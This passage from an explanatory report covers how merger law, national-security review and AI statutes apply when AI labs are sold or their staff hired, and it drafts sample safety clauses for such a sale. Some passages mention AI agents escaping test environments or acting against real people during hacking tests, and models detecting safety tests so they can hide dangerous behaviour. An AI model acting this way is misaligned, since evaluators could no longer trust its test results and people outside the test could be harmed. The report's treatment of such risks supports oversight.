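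The Act also covers assets such as software and trade secrets, and acquiring the right to use one can be enough to bring a deal under it. The first deal ministers blocked under the Act, in July 2022, would have licensed the University of Manchester's vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company. Ministers could therefore probably review the license in a license-and-hire deal if the technology had a strong enough connection to the UK.

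The Act does not define national security, so ministers have wide discretion over what counts. A model that could help criminals shut down hospitals would surely count as a national security risk, while a chatbot that gives teenagers bad advice probably would not. The Act is also poorly suited to banning military use, because the officials who apply it may want the armed forces to have the technology.

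UK ministers can also intervene in mergers on three public-interest grounds: media plurality, financial stability and the ability to deal with public health emergencies. They can add grounds with Parliament's approval. They added financial stability in October 2008, within weeks of Lloyds agreeing to buy the failing bank HBOS, so that this ground could outweigh the damage to competition. A government could add AI safety the same way, although the merger would normally still have to meet the size tests.

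### What American telecoms companies agreed to

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has unusually broad discretion. A company that buys broadcasting or wireless licenses needs the FCC's approval, and the FCC must find that the transfer serves the public interest. Aquila and Yuh describe in *The Regulatory Minefield* how the FCC has recently used this power to change the way companies run themselves.

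In May 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved Verizon's $20 billion purchase of the broadband company Frontier, one day after Verizon agreed to cut back its diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs. T-Mobile made similar commitments that July for its own deals. Later that month, the FCC approved Skydance's merger with Paramount, which owns CBS, after Skydance agreed to internal oversight intended to "root out" political bias. In December AT&T promised to end its DEI programs, and the FCC expressly relied on that promise when it let AT&T buy wireless licenses from UScellular.

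The DEI promises had little to do with phone service. If the FCC can get a phone company to change its hiring goals, it could presumably get one to set up an AI safety board. Aquila and Yuh name AI oversight as a possible subject of future conditions.

Aquila and Yuh, both corporate lawyers, see several problems with the practice. Directors have to set lasting, company-wide policies under the time pressure of a deal, and the conditions may reflect little more than the views of whoever runs the agency. Once a company has given up one policy to win approval, employees and investors may assume that the others are negotiable too. Merger contracts also set how hard a buyer must try to get approval, but their drafters had competition remedies in mind, so a seller could sue a buyer that refused to change its internal policies.

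A further objection is that a regulator with this much discretion could require an AI lab to keep its safety board, or to abolish it if the regulator considered the board politically biased. Courts would rarely rule on either demand, because a company that has accepted a condition to complete its deal has little reason to challenge it afterwards.

The FCC has little power over AI labs. A lab does not need its permission to train or sell a model, and the FCC would review the sale of a lab only if the sale also transferred communications licenses. No other US agency licenses AI labs either.

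### An American buyer and an American lab

Suppose a large American software company buys an American for-profit lab. CFIUS has no jurisdiction, because the buyer is not foreign. An attorney general cannot use charity law, even if the lab is a public benefit corporation, because that is still a for-profit company. The FTC or the Justice Department can review the purchase, but only for its effect on competition.

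No US authority could then make its approval depend on, say, a ban on publishing the model's weights. This is a serious gap, because the US has many of the leading labs and most of the companies rich enough to buy them. The founders could still ask for such a ban in the sale contract.

### Why nobody reviewed the DeepMind sale

Britain did not yet have the National Security and Investment Act when Google, a foreign buyer, acquired DeepMind in 2014. At the time, ministers could intervene in a merger on national security grounds only if it met the ordinary size tests, with an exception for some defense contractors.

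DeepMind was too small to meet those tests because they measured sales, not the price Google paid. It had almost no revenue, while the UK threshold was £70 million. DeepMind also had no product that would add to Google's share of a British market. The EU threshold required at least two of the companies to have large sales in Europe. In the US, the price was high enough for a filing, but an exemption for foreign companies with few American sales or assets probably applied.

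This was typical of the period. The CMA's *Appendix F* notes that the five largest technology companies made more than 400 acquisitions between 2008 and 2018. Competition authorities reviewed only a handful and blocked none.

A similar sale would be easier to review today. A&O Shearman describes a newer test that lets the CMA investigate if one company supplies at least 33% of some product in the UK and has UK turnover above £350 million, as long as the other has a UK connection. Google's search business would easily meet this test. Germany and Austria have thresholds based on deal value. But the CMA would still have to find a competition problem before it could set terms, so British ministers, acting on national security grounds, would have a better chance of getting safety conditions.

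### How Microsoft got Inflection's team

In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's staff, including two of its three founders, Karén Simonyan and DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) describes the agreements that accompanied the hiring:

- Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive license to Inflection's intellectual property, so the staff could keep using what they had built.
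- Microsoft also paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring.
- Inflection got a larger line of credit from Microsoft.
- Some of the former staff would help Inflection during a transition period.

The CMA removed the prices from its published decision, but MSPoweruser's *UK's CMA greenlights Microsoft's hire of Inflection top AI minds* puts the deal at $650 million. Inflection kept its chatbot, Pi, and ownership of its technology. Microsoft told the CMA that it had not wanted to buy the whole company because it already had a chatbot.

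In a deal like this, a lab's safety commitments may not carry over to the company that hires its staff. Inflection was a public benefit corporation, but the duties of that status stayed with Inflection when the people who had built its models went to work for Microsoft, an ordinary company. A safety clause triggered only by a purchase of Inflection's shares would not have applied to Microsoft either.

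### A merger, but a harmless one

Microsoft argued that it had only recruited staff, because the employees had resigned one by one, some had gone elsewhere, and Inflection was free to license its technology to others.

The CMA decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger. In UK law, a merger brings two "enterprises" under common control, and an enterprise is a set of business activities, which need not be a whole company. The CMA concluded that Microsoft could continue part of what Inflection had been doing, because AI technology soon goes out of date without the people who develop it. Acquiring nearly the whole team and its know-how would have been enough, and the license made the case stronger.

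The CMA also had to show that the companies together supplied at least 25% of a product in the UK and that the deal had increased their share. Inflection added no more than five percentage points. The CMA counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's, on the grounds that Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy. Without ChatGPT, the combined share might not have reached 25%. The UK government later began consulting on changes that could narrow this test, according to WilmerHale's *UK Merger Control in 2024/25* (2025).

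On September 4, 2024, the CMA cleared the Inflection deal because Pi had few users and had struggled to attract more. The CMA can impose conditions only if it finds a competition problem, so it could not have added a safety term, however dangerous Inflection's models were. Its ruling on jurisdiction will still make it harder for the next buyer to claim that hiring a whole lab is ordinary recruitment.

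The European Commission also considered the deal a merger but never ruled on its effects. Seven member states had asked it to investigate, then withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court limited such referrals, as The Star's *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says* (2024) reports. The Dutch authority, ACM, said the deal fell below its thresholds and that it had no power to review smaller deals.

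Brazil's competition authority, CADE, does have that power. In May 2026 it ordered Microsoft and Inflection to notify the deal, reasoning that a startup's main assets are often its intellectual property and skilled staff. Two months later it cleared the deal without restrictions (Baumert, 2026, *Brazil clears Microsoft-Inflection AI deal after Tribunal required notification*), more than two years after the staff had moved to Microsoft.

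### Character.AI, Groq and partial stakes

In 2024 Google rehired the founders of Character.AI, a chatbot startup, and took a non-exclusive license to its technology. Fortune (2025) reported that the Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured the deal to avoid merger review. The department has announced no action since. CADE, Brazil's competition authority, closed its case in May 2026, partly because so much time had passed. It said the closure did not mean similar deals would be approved automatically, and it opened investigations into Google's arrangements with two other startups, Windsurf and Hume AI.

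Nvidia announced a deal with Groq, a rival AI chip designer, in December 2025. It took a non-exclusive license and hired Groq's founder and several other executives. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives the price as $17 billion, while Warren and Blumenthal (2026), two senators who wrote to Nvidia about the deal, put it at $20 billion. The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid antitrust scrutiny, and has sent the company a formal request for information.

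The Justice Department could seek fines over Nvidia's Groq deal but probably will not undo it, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. In 2025 the maximum fine for failing to report a merger was about $53,000 a day, so a year-long violation would cost Nvidia less than $20 million. Nvidia has since used a similar structure with the AI lab Poolside, paying $6 billion for a license and hiring 109 of its staff.

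US agencies can challenge deals that companies did not have to report, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026). Torys (2026) gives the current reporting threshold as $133.9 million. In January 2026, FTC Chair Ferguson said the agency was beginning to examine talent acquisitions, as reported in Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). Even a successful challenge would have to rest on competition, so it would produce a safety condition only if the company offered one.

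A large company can also gain influence over a lab without hiring its staff. According to Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*, authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed eight AI deals since late 2023 and found nearly all of them to be outside merger law. The CMA found that Microsoft had strong influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it, partly because OpenAI had become less dependent on Microsoft for computing power. Extending merger law to cover this kind of influence would help regulators intervene earlier, but it could also catch ordinary investments, as Vaithyanathan acknowledges.

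### Laws that bind whoever owns the lab

A general AI law avoids most of these problems because it applies regardless of who owns the lab or whether its last deal counted as a merger. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, so a small lab training a sufficiently powerful model can come under the stricter rules because a big company bought it.

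The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with Alphabet's 2024 revenue, the limit would be about $10.5 billion.

Older laws can also apply to a new owner or partner. Families sued both Google and Character.AI over teenagers' suicides, although Google had never bought the startup. The two companies agreed in principle to settle (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The FTC also has consumer-protection powers that do not depend on a merger. In September 2026, the agency was reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (Deutscher, 2026, *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks*).

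These laws make some deal-specific terms less necessary. A seller no longer has to write a duty to report serious incidents into the deal, because the law already imposes one, and a government agency will enforce it even if the founders have lost interest. Federal inspectors played a similar role at Mission Hospital.

SB 53 largely lets each developer write its own safety framework. A new owner can weaken the framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, though a sale contract could forbid such changes. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act gives an outside board the power to halt a release, and neither would enforce the military ban that DeepMind's founders wanted. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, and SB 53 does not prohibit military work. A seller who wants that kind of promise still has to get it from the buyer before the sale closes.

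## A worked example: drafting a safety condition for the sale of an AI lab

Suppose a large American software company agrees to buy an American for-profit AI lab for $30 billion. No US authority could make its approval depend on a general safety term, so the lab's founders have to get one from the buyer before they sign. The buyer's lawyers offer a single sentence that promises to "maintain the lab's commitment to safety."

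A court would struggle to say what this sentence forbids. HCA and North Carolina have spent three years in court over much more specific wording.

### Which models, and what counts as a release

The founders might first try to protect "the lab's models". That wording would start to fail once the buyer merged the lab with its own researchers, as Google did with DeepMind. It is safer to define the models by the computing power used to train them, whichever part of the buyer's group does the training:

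> A covered model is any general-purpose AI model that the buyer, or a company it controls, trains with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and any model built from the lab's code or weights.

California's SB 53 uses the same figure. Developers keep building more capable models with the same computing power, so the figure will have to come down over time.

The buyer can fairly object that it is buying one lab, while this definition would send all its most advanced models to outside testers. If it refuses, the founders could limit the definition to models built from the lab's code or weights. But engineers rewrite code constantly, and within a few years the two sides would be arguing over whether any of the lab's work was left.

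"Release" should include use by the buyer's own staff and publication of the weights. That definition would still not have covered the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, so dangerous tests need their own rule. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar accident when agents in one of its hacking tests took action against real people. It paused its riskiest tests. It then tightened limits on internet access, introduced live monitoring and rethought how it designs tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The contract could require similar controls whenever the buyer tests a covered model's hacking skills.

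### A test the buyer can fail

The main clause promises a result, not an activity:

> The buyer shall not release a covered model until the tester certifies in writing that it has run every test on the current list and that no result reached the level for delay.

The first list might include tests of whether a model can help an untrained person make a biological or chemical weapon, break into well-defended computer systems, or get out of its test environment. The tester would have 30 days with the finished model, starting when the buyer had handed over everything the tester needed.

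Each test needs a level at which the release has to wait. For hacking, that level might be breaking into three of 20 realistic company networks without human help. If a model reached it, the buyer could add safeguards and ask for a retest. The tester could also delay any model once, for up to 30 days, over a danger not on the list, if it gave written reasons. The buyer could challenge either kind of delay before an arbitrator, who would have ten days to rule.

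Negotiators will probably draw fixed lines in the wrong places, an objection in keeping with Hassabis's preference for trust over formal governance. Three networks out of 20, for example, is a guess. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A contract signed in 2023 might have required thorough tests of finished chatbots but none for agents that escape while the lab is still building them.

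But the harm from a misplaced line depends on what happens when a model crosses it. The buyer loses some weeks if the line is too strict. If it is too lax, the tester still has its one discretionary delay, and a cautious head of the lab can wait longer than the contract's minimum.

### Who could test and monitor the lab

The tester examines the models, while a separate monitoring trustee checks that the buyer follows the contract. A buyer that already runs a leading lab may also have an outside auditor. On September 29, 2026, six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a safety accord with the White House. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) lists the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor and an independent board committee.

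The accord is a public pledge, and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year, and said they would "aim to" have the board committees meet by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026). Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

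A company could therefore meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor that never reported anything. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor also has the conflict of interest that distorted pollution audits in Gujarat. The pledges could still help the founders, because a company that signed the accord can hardly claim that outside auditing is unworkable. Under the sale contract, the founders' representative would choose the tester and the trustee, and the buyer could object only to a conflict of interest. The buyer would fill a fund at closing to pay both the tester and the trustee.

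The AI Security Institute has the expertise to be the tester, but it says it isn't trying to impose requirements on developers, so it may not want to decide when a company can release a product. METR, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, is another candidate. The contract should also name substitutes. If the contract had named only the institute, the pause in the institute's riskiest tests could have delayed releases through no fault of the buyer, or given the buyer an excuse to release products without a certificate.

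Even a capable tester can get misleading results. OpenAI says its newer models can often recognize a test (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026), and a model that does may give the answers its evaluators expect. A pass is therefore weaker evidence than a failure, because a model might hide dangerous behavior during a test but has less reason to fake it.

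The contract can reduce this problem by giving the tester realistic data and tools, records of the model's behavior during training and staff use, and the reasoning the model writes out before acting. If the tester concludes that the model recognized a test, the tester should disregard a pass and rely on the other evidence. This approach may not work for long. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

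The trustee would need the release schedule, the test results, the incident records and the right to interview staff without their managers present. The buyer would report any escape or unauthorized access within 72 hours and send a full compliance report every six months. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force also told labs to report rogue behavior, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). A deadline in the contract would still bind the buyer if the task force stopped pursuing these reports.

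### Why Auris's sellers went to court

Someone also needs a reason to sue. The sellers of Auris Health, a surgical robot maker, had a strong financial one. Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought the company in 2019 for $3.4 billion in cash and agreed to pay up to $2.35 billion more if its robots reached ten targets for regulatory clearance and sales. J&J promised to pursue the clearances as hard as it would for its own "priority medical device products".

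*Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (LeGrow, 2026), a Delaware Supreme Court ruling, describes what J&J did instead. Within days of closing, J&J set up a contest between Auris's main robot, iPlatform, and a robot from its own joint venture. More than 80 Auris employees had to leave their planned work to prepare. iPlatform won, but J&J then combined the two programs and moved over 200 people from the rival project onto the iPlatform team. One of the original engineering teams lost every member within a year.

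In 2020 J&J wrote down the future payments to zero, which produced an accounting gain of about $984 million, and its executives told Auris staff that the targets had been "canceled". By the end of 2021 J&J had abandoned iPlatform, and it never paid any of the $2.35 billion.

The contract named Fortis Advisors to represent all the former shareholders, and Fortis sued in October 2020. The trial judge awarded more than $1 billion. On January 12, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of her ruling, and the final judgment two weeks later was for about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented Fortis.

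Fortis was in a much stronger position than Ben & Jerry's directors because it was claiming money that J&J owed to the people Fortis represented. Appointing one representative also means that scattered shareholders don't have to organize a lawsuit.

The promise of effort was enforceable partly because it included a comparison. The judge could compare J&J's efforts with its treatment of Velys, its own orthopedic robot, whose teams had aggressive deadlines and cash bonuses. A safety contract could similarly require the buyer to test each covered model at least as thoroughly as the most heavily tested model the buyer released in the year before the sale.

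The court also upheld a finding of fraud. J&J's chief executive had described a $100 million payment as almost certain, without mentioning that a patient had died in a related study. J&J argued that the contract ruled out the fraud claim, but Auris had never disclaimed reliance on what J&J said outside the contract. Founders who hear promises about safety during negotiations should refuse to sign such a disclaimer.

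Auris's shareholders recovered money, but the judgment did not lead to the robot being used in hospitals. A payment tied to the wrong target could even make an AI lab less safe. If the founders would get $2 billion once the lab's next model reached a sales target, they would have a reason to rush its release.

### When the named test no longer exists

Auris's shareholders lost on the first iPlatform target, which was worth $400 million. The contract required a "510(k)" clearance, which is for devices similar to ones already on the market. After the sale, the regulator decided that new robots like iPlatform would need a different kind of approval. The trial judge thought J&J should have pursued that approval anyway.

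The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, because the parties had named only the 510(k) route even though the regulator had signaled the change before they signed. About $300 million of the original award depended on this target, according to *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud* by Weinstein, Richter and colleagues. Under LeGrow's ruling, courts will not add protections that "easily could have been drafted".

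Sidley's *Delaware Supreme Court Makes Earnouts Less Risky For Buyers* (2026) argues that the decision reduces the risk to buyers of agreeing to later payments. That may make it easier for founders to get such a payment, but they will have to write more of the protection themselves. *Earnout Lessons from Del. Supreme Court Decision in J&J v. Fortis Advisors* (2026) passes on a law firm's advice to plan for a regulator that drops, replaces or changes the approval named in the contract. AI tests will probably go out of date much faster than medical approvals, so the founders need a procedure for changing them:

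> A panel of three reviews the list every six months. The buyer appoints one member, the founders' representative appoints another, and those two choose the third. The panel may add a test by majority vote. It may replace a test only with one that covers the same danger at least as strictly, and the old test applies until the new one is ready.

If the first two members cannot agree on the third, an arbitration body should choose one. The words "at least as strictly" will cause some arguments, because two tests may measure the same danger on different scales. The panel should also be able to drop a test by unanimous vote, because otherwise the buyer could spend years testing for a danger that turned out not to exist.

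The condition would last ten years, like Google's promises about Fitbit. If the buyer wants to pay less or take on fewer obligations, the founders should give up some of the initial tests before they shorten the term, because the panel can add tests later but cannot extend the contract.

### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose the buyer would gain $500 million by releasing a model without a certificate, and the founders have a 25% chance of detecting and proving the breach. To deter a buyer that cares only about money, the penalty must exceed $500 million divided by 0.25, or $2 billion. The penalty would have to be more than $1 billion if better access for the trustee raised the chance to 50%, and more than $5 billion if the chance fell to 10%.

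Most of the sums from real cases are far too small:

| Case | Amount | Largest gain it would deter at a 25% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Live Nation, each violation under the 2020 decree | $1 million | $250,000 |
| Live Nation, each violation under the proposed 2026 settlement | $5 million | $1.25 million |
| T-Mobile, mishandled data | $60 million | $15 million |
| Facebook, misleading answers about WhatsApp | €110 million | €27.5 million |
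| J&J, Auris judgment | $811 million | About $203 million |
| Facebook, 2019 privacy settlement | $5 billion | $1.25 billion |
| Google, maximum EU fine over Fitbit | About $35 billion | About $8.75 billion |

Only Facebook's privacy settlement and the maximum Fitbit fine would deter a breach worth $500 million to the buyer. T-Mobile's fine would be too small even if the founders were certain to prove the breach. The comparison is rough, because these companies may have had much less to gain, and the Auris judgment was compensation, not a penalty.

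The calculation also leaves out the delay before the buyer pays. Fortis waited more than five years for its final judgment. If the buyer discounts future payments at 10% a year, a $2 billion penalty paid after that long is equivalent to paying about $1.2 billion today. Unless the contract added interest, the penalty would have to be about $3.3 billion to have the same effect as $2 billion paid immediately.

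The people who decide to release a model early may also have collected their bonuses and left before the company pays anything. And some buyers may see the gain as almost unlimited. A buyer that thought being first to AGI was worth $1 trillion would need to face a $4 trillion penalty, which no company could pay. But a smaller penalty may deter a buyer that expects to lose customers or key researchers over a breach.

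The founders can't rely on a $2 billion fine in the contract. American courts generally refuse to enforce a sum that punishes a breach instead of estimating the loss, and the founders may lose nothing if the buyer skips a safety test. English law is more flexible. In *Cavendish Square v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court let the buyer of an advertising business withhold later payments from a seller who had broken a promise not to compete.

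One solution is to make the money part of the price. The contract would set the price at $32 billion and return $2 billion if the buyer keeps its safety promises. This makes some commercial sense, because the lab is worth more to a buyer that can release models whenever it likes. But the buyer could then argue that the extra $2 billion bought it permission to ignore the tests. If the contract denies this and also lets the founders ask a court to stop the release, the payment starts to look like a fine again. Careful drafting can reduce this problem but probably can't remove it.

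### Escrow, a veto share or a trust

A bank would hold the $2 billion in escrow from closing. If the trustee certified that the buyer had complied for ten years, the buyer would get the money back. If an arbitrator found a serious breach, the sellers would receive $400 million and the rest would go to a charity that funds safety research. The sellers' share would be large enough to justify a long lawsuit, and giving the rest to charity would leave them less reason to invent a breach.

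If the buyer could earn five percentage points more on the money elsewhere, escrow would cost it $100 million a year, or $1 billion over the full term. Returning $200 million each year would cut the total to about $550 million, but only $400 million would be left at the start of the ninth year, when the models might be much more dangerous. The buyer could also pay the sellers to drop a claim, so any settlement should require the charity's consent.

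A veto share would let its holder, perhaps a nonprofit, block a release without a certificate or the publication of a model's weights. Like the government with its veto at U.S. Steel, the holder could act before any harm occurred. The main drawback is delay. If a model would earn $10 million a day, a mistaken 30-day veto would cost the buyer $300 million. The buyer would probably also offer less for the lab.

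A veto attached only to the lab would not cover the buyer's other subsidiaries. The buyer might also merge the lab into a new company and cancel the share. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), Delaware's Supreme Court gave a class of shareholders a vote on such a merger because the company's charter covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Without similar words, the share's holder might have no vote. The holder also needs its own money, since it may be reluctant to veto the plans of a company that funds it.

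If a trust appointed some of the lab's directors, they could notice problems earlier, because directors see plans and budgets long before a release. But the buyer could lose a tax benefit. A subsidiary can join its parent's US tax group only if the parent has at least 80% of its voting power and value. If the trust appointed most of the directors, the buyer probably couldn't use the lab's losses to reduce its own taxes. If the lab lost $2 billion a year, those losses would have saved the buyer up to $420 million a year at the 21% federal rate, although the lab might be able to use them itself later.

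Letting the trust appoint one director in five might avoid the tax problem, but the other four could outvote that director. Directors of a wholly owned subsidiary must also serve the parent's interests, so the trust should own some shares, and the lab's charter should make safety the only consideration in release decisions. Even then, the buyer could cut the lab's budget, withhold information from the directors, or try to change who is eligible to serve on the board, as Magnum did at Ben & Jerry's.

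Escrow is probably the easiest of the three to get from a buyer, because the buyer keeps full control of the lab and can calculate the cost in advance. But escrow cannot stop a release, and no payment would make published weights secret again. The founders should therefore also ask for a veto over publishing weights, even if they have to accept a lower price.
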